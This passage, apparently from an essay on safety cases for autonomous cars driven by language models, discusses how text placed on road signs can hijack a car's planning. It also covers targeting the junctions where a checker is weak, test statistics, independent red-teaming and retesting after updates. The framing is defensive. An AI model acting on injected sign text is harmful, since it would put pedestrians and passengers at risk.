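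The protection was also less effective when Wang and colleagues redesigned the attack for the complete system. The violation rate rose by about 70%, presumably in percentage points because it had started at zero. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists another attack, on detection and tracking software, that caused crashes with a 95% success rate. A developer therefore can't estimate the correction rate from tests of attacks aimed only at the model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the original stop-sign result as a reason to run closed-loop tests on hardware.

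A checker with a low average miss rate can also fail often in particular places. Suppose it misses 0.5% of dangerous plans at 99% of junctions but half of them at the remaining 1%, perhaps because a wall blocks its view. Its average miss rate is still about 1%. If attackers put all their signs at the weak junctions, the expected number of serious injuries rises from 0.1 to 5 a year, with no change in the number of signs or the breach rate.

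### What statistics can support against an adversary

A confidence interval describes cases chosen in the same way as the test cases. A random sample of roads can give a fair estimate of how often rain and worn paint cause trouble, because they occur regardless of a car's weak points. An attacker selects the place, the words and the moment to exploit those weak points, so an interval from a random sample doesn't apply to attacks.

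The fog and noise tests on Alpamayo R1 show how much an attacker could gain by choosing the scene. The disturbances changed the reasoning trace 34% of the time on average. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the trace stayed the same under all eight disturbances in 26.5% of the clips and changed under every one in 2.5%, or about 50 clips. If the trace had been equally likely to change in every clip, about 4% of clips would have kept the same trace throughout and almost none would have changed every time. An attacker who could recognise the 50 or so scenes where the trace always changed, and target only those, would have raised the success rate from 34% to 100%. A changed trace doesn't necessarily mean a crash, but dangerous plans may be concentrated in particular scenes in the same way.

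Random testing is also an expensive way to rule out even an unskilled attacker. The zero-breach bound gives the highest breach rate compatible with a clean test. At that rate, an attacker who tried as many random signs as the tester did would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To keep the chance of success below 1% for an attacker with *m* random tries, the tester needs

clean test cases ≈ 3 ÷ (0.01 ÷ *m*) = 300 × *m*

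Showing that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 1% chance of success would take 300,000 tests without a breach. Even that many would not be enough against an attacker who learns from each failure, as the program in the CHAI study did, because such an attacker needs fewer tries than the calculation assumes.

A developer can limit a safety claim to an attacker with specified resources, for example someone who can print signs of up to one square metre and test 10,000 of them on a copy of the system, but can't access the model's parameters. Skilled testers then get the same access and at least as many tries. If they find no way to send the car into an occupied crosswalk, the developer can report that result along with how much testing they did. The result is evidence of how hard such a weakness is to find, but it doesn't show how likely one is to exist.

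The testers should also record how many signs they had tried when they found each breach. If they found the last new breach after 500 signs, trying another few thousand would probably reveal little. If they were still finding new breaches at 9,000, they stopped too early.

Statistics can still help if the tester samples places at random and runs a full search at each. Suppose the search fails at all 300 junctions in a random sample. With 95% confidence, this attacker could succeed at no more than 1% of the city's junctions. But in a city with 5,000 junctions, that could still be 50, and the attacker might need only one. The developer should also test the junctions that look most dangerous, such as those where the checker has a poor view, and report those results separately from the random sample's.

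A safety case also needs evidence for the limits it assumes on attackers. A stolen copy of the model would give attackers access to its parameters, and a published attack phrase would let other attackers skip the search for one. Either event should prompt a review of the safety claim.

### Setting the acceptance criteria

Priyadershi and Frtunikj's 15% error budget for camera noise is the closest thing to a numerical criterion in the driving studies. It limits the average path error, but it can't be used to determine how many injuries would be acceptable.

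A developer could instead start with a limit on harm and work backwards. Suppose the limit for hostile text is 0.01 serious injuries a year, and the other invented figures stay the same. The chance that the rest of the car fails to correct a breach can then be at most

0.01 ÷ (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.001, or 0.1%

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 dangerous plans with no failures. At a 20% breach rate, the model would need about 15,000 runs to produce that many, but injecting the plans directly takes only 3,000 runs. The most important assumption is how many signs attackers put up. If they put up ten times as many, the same car would exceed the risk limit tenfold.

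A safety case shouldn't accept a known, repeatable attack because the average risk is low. If testers find a phrase that reliably sends the car towards people, attempts to use it may increase once others learn of it, even if they have been rare so far. A sensible second criterion is that no known attack within the stated limits can cause a severe outcome in the complete car. Wrong turns and needless stops need separate limits, because a chain that counts only serious injuries leaves out harmless diversions.

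The developer should set all these limits before testing, and someone else should approve them. Otherwise the developer could too easily choose limits that the product happens to meet.

### Independent testers and reviewers

Developers know their system best, and their help makes testing more effective. But they also have a launch date and may stop searching when the results look good. An outside team should be able to choose its own attacks and publish its failure counts, and its pay shouldn't depend on the car passing.

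Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found a third of the weaknesses on the first team's list, so its 10 may be about a third of all the weaknesses, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams found 18, which would leave about 12 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, but the estimate is still more informative than a statement that two teams looked carefully.

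Reviewers can disagree about what counts as a good objection. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed how two experts had rated objections, or defeaters, that a language model wrote for two safety cases. One case was for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. There, the experts gave the same rating to the reasons behind 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as chance would produce. They agreed more on which part of the case each defeater affected, but Cohen's kappa was still only 0.44.

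Reviewers may disagree about whether to dismiss a defeater, which is an objection to the safety case. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording who raised each defeater, what expertise they had and why the team accepted or rejected it. A later reviewer can then reconsider a rejected defeater without having to think of it again.

### Retesting after an update

A safety case for one version of a model doesn't automatically apply to the next. Some of the evidence can carry over, depending on what changed:

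| Change | Evidence that may carry over | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Threat analysis, tests of the checker | Breach rates, past attacks and a new search |
| Retrained or distilled model | Threat analysis, tests of the checker with injected paths | All breach rates, plus checker tests with the new model's own bad plans |
| New camera | Tests of braking | Legibility of signs, breach rates, physical trials and the comparison with the simulator |
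| New checker | Tests of the model alone | Tests of correction and all closed-loop results |
| New city | Tests of braking on similar roads | Threat analysis, languages, sign types and junctions |

To decide what carries over, engineers need to know which version each piece of evidence came from and what assumptions it depends on. Gohar and colleagues designed a one-page record for this, the Defeater Card. From 46 papers, they derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including the version in which it was found, the conditions in which it applies, the events that should prompt a new review, and the risk that remains after a fix. They have demonstrated the cards in only two case studies and have not tested them with users, so there is little evidence that the cards improve a safety case in practice.

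The cards could be especially useful for families of models. If testers find that a sign misleads a large model, the developer can open the same card for every smaller model distilled from it, because the sign may mislead those models too. The developer can't assume that their breach rates will match the large model's.

Past attacks gradually lose value as tests. Once a developer has trained a model on them, a good result may show only that the model learned those examples. Independent testers could keep some attacks secret and replace any that leak. They should also run the old and new versions of the model on the same scenes, because a stable average score can hide new failures in scenes the old version handled safely.

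Frequent updates also raise the chance that a model passes when it shouldn't. If a model's true breach rate is exactly at the limit, a test with 95% confidence will wrongly pass it about 5% of the time. If a developer tests 12 such models in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Combining results from several versions would help only if the versions behaved alike, which the tests are meant to establish. Releasing fewer updates or running larger tests would be safer.

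Monitoring can reveal problems that testing missed, provided the developer tracks overruled plans and doesn't wait for injuries. With the invented figures above, the checker would correct 198 of about 200 breaches a year, and there would be one serious injury every ten years. A rise in overruled plans would therefore show up much sooner than a rise in injuries. If several plans were overruled at the same junction, the developer would have good reason to send somebody to look for a sign that might be causing them. The count wouldn't include breaches that the checker misses, so the developer also needs to review a sample of ordinary drives.

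### Open-ended language and finite tests

No finite set of tests can cover every sentence a model might read. People can always write another one, in another language or with another spelling, and the model may respond to it in a way that nobody predicted. But the developer can choose a safety claim that doesn't depend on testing every sentence.

Developers could restrict what reaches the model. Separate software could recognise official road signs, pass on their meanings from a fixed list, and blur all other lettering in the images. It could also match a passenger's speech to a short list of manoeuvres, as SafeDriveVLA does. Six manoeuvres in nine driving situations give only 54 combinations, so testers can examine each one under many traffic conditions.

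A car that blurs unofficial text can't read a handwritten "road flooded" notice, and reading such notices is part of the reason for using a language model. The blurring software may also miss some text, so the developer has to test it against attacks as well. Still, "this software removes unofficial text" is a narrower claim than "the model responds safely to any text", and testers can measure how often the software fails.

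An independent checker allows the stronger claim that the car will not enter an occupied crosswalk, whatever the model proposes. Somebody could write anything on a sign, but a car travelling at 30 km/h can reach only a small area in the next second. Engineers can analyse the car's possible movements without knowing which words led to them, as long as the checker has reliable measurements of the people nearby and the road surface.

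This answers the objection only for collisions that the checker can prevent. A simple collision checker would still allow a legal turn in the wrong direction or a needless stop, so for those the developer would have to rely on restricted inputs and on searches by a bounded attacker. That weaker evidence may be enough on a quiet street, where a wrong turn or a sudden stop usually does little harm. On a motorway, stopping without a reason can kill people, so a developer with only this evidence should keep motorways out of the operational design domain.
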